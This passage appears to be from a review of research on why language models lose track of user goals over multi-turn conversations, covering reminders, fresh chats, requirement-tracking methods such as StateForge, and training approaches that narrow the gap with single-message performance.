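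Repeating the goal usually helps, though not with every model. In Dongre and colleagues' experiments, reminders reduced simulated customers' average drift by 6–12%, but slightly raised the estimated level of drift for LLaMA-3.1-70B in the rewriting task. In Kruthof's experiment, having the model go back over the brief cut the share of failing proposals from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

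In the second and third rows of the table, the model gets the same list of requirements, once at the end of the old conversation and once in a new one. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher in the new conversation, and GPT-4o mini 18 points higher. The old conversation evidently lowered the scores, most likely because it contained the model's own early answers. A user whose chat has gone wrong may therefore do better to write out what they want in a new chat than to keep correcting the model. Deleting the earlier replies doesn't always help, though. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, keeping them made models more likely to reuse outdated values but also helped them remember small constraints.

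A summary can fail by keeping both an old requirement and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which one is current. Zhang and colleagues' repair method, StateForge, instead uses a separate model to update a list of active requirements after every user message. This model deletes anything the user has replaced, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The software then places the list just before the user's latest message.

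StateForge raised the average score by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Supplying a perfectly accurate list raised it to 54.9, still 22.9 points below the score for a single message. The old conversation stayed in the context, so this is more evidence that it interferes. StateForge showed no clear advantage over an ordinary recap that used the same number of model calls and tokens, so its benefit may come from restating the current requirements at the right moment rather than from its format.

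Simpler versions of these ideas made almost no difference on *TurnFlow*. Telling models to track the user's requirements, summarise them or check their own answers produced overall pass rates of 36.8% to 37.7%, compared with 37.2% without those instructions. In one case, a model told to track requirements treated the user's general liking for do-it-yourself jobs as a rule and advised them to replace their own electrical panel.

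Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the whole task in one message, the student gets it over several turns, and training moves the student's behaviour towards the teacher's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. For goals that the user revises, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples of a teacher reasoning through each change. This closed a little over a third of the gap but lowered performance on single-message tasks by about 3 points.

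Training conversations may not need to be long. On TurnWise, adding more than two user turns to the training examples brought no clear benefit. They probably do need to contain the specific difficulty the model should learn to handle, such as missing information or a change of mind.

An app limited to certain topics needs to keep the model from both losing goals and following outdated ones, because the developer's instructions should stay fixed while the user's requirements change. Repeating the system prompt word for word suits the developer's instructions, and keeping an updated list suits the user's requirements, but none of these experiments combined the two methods.
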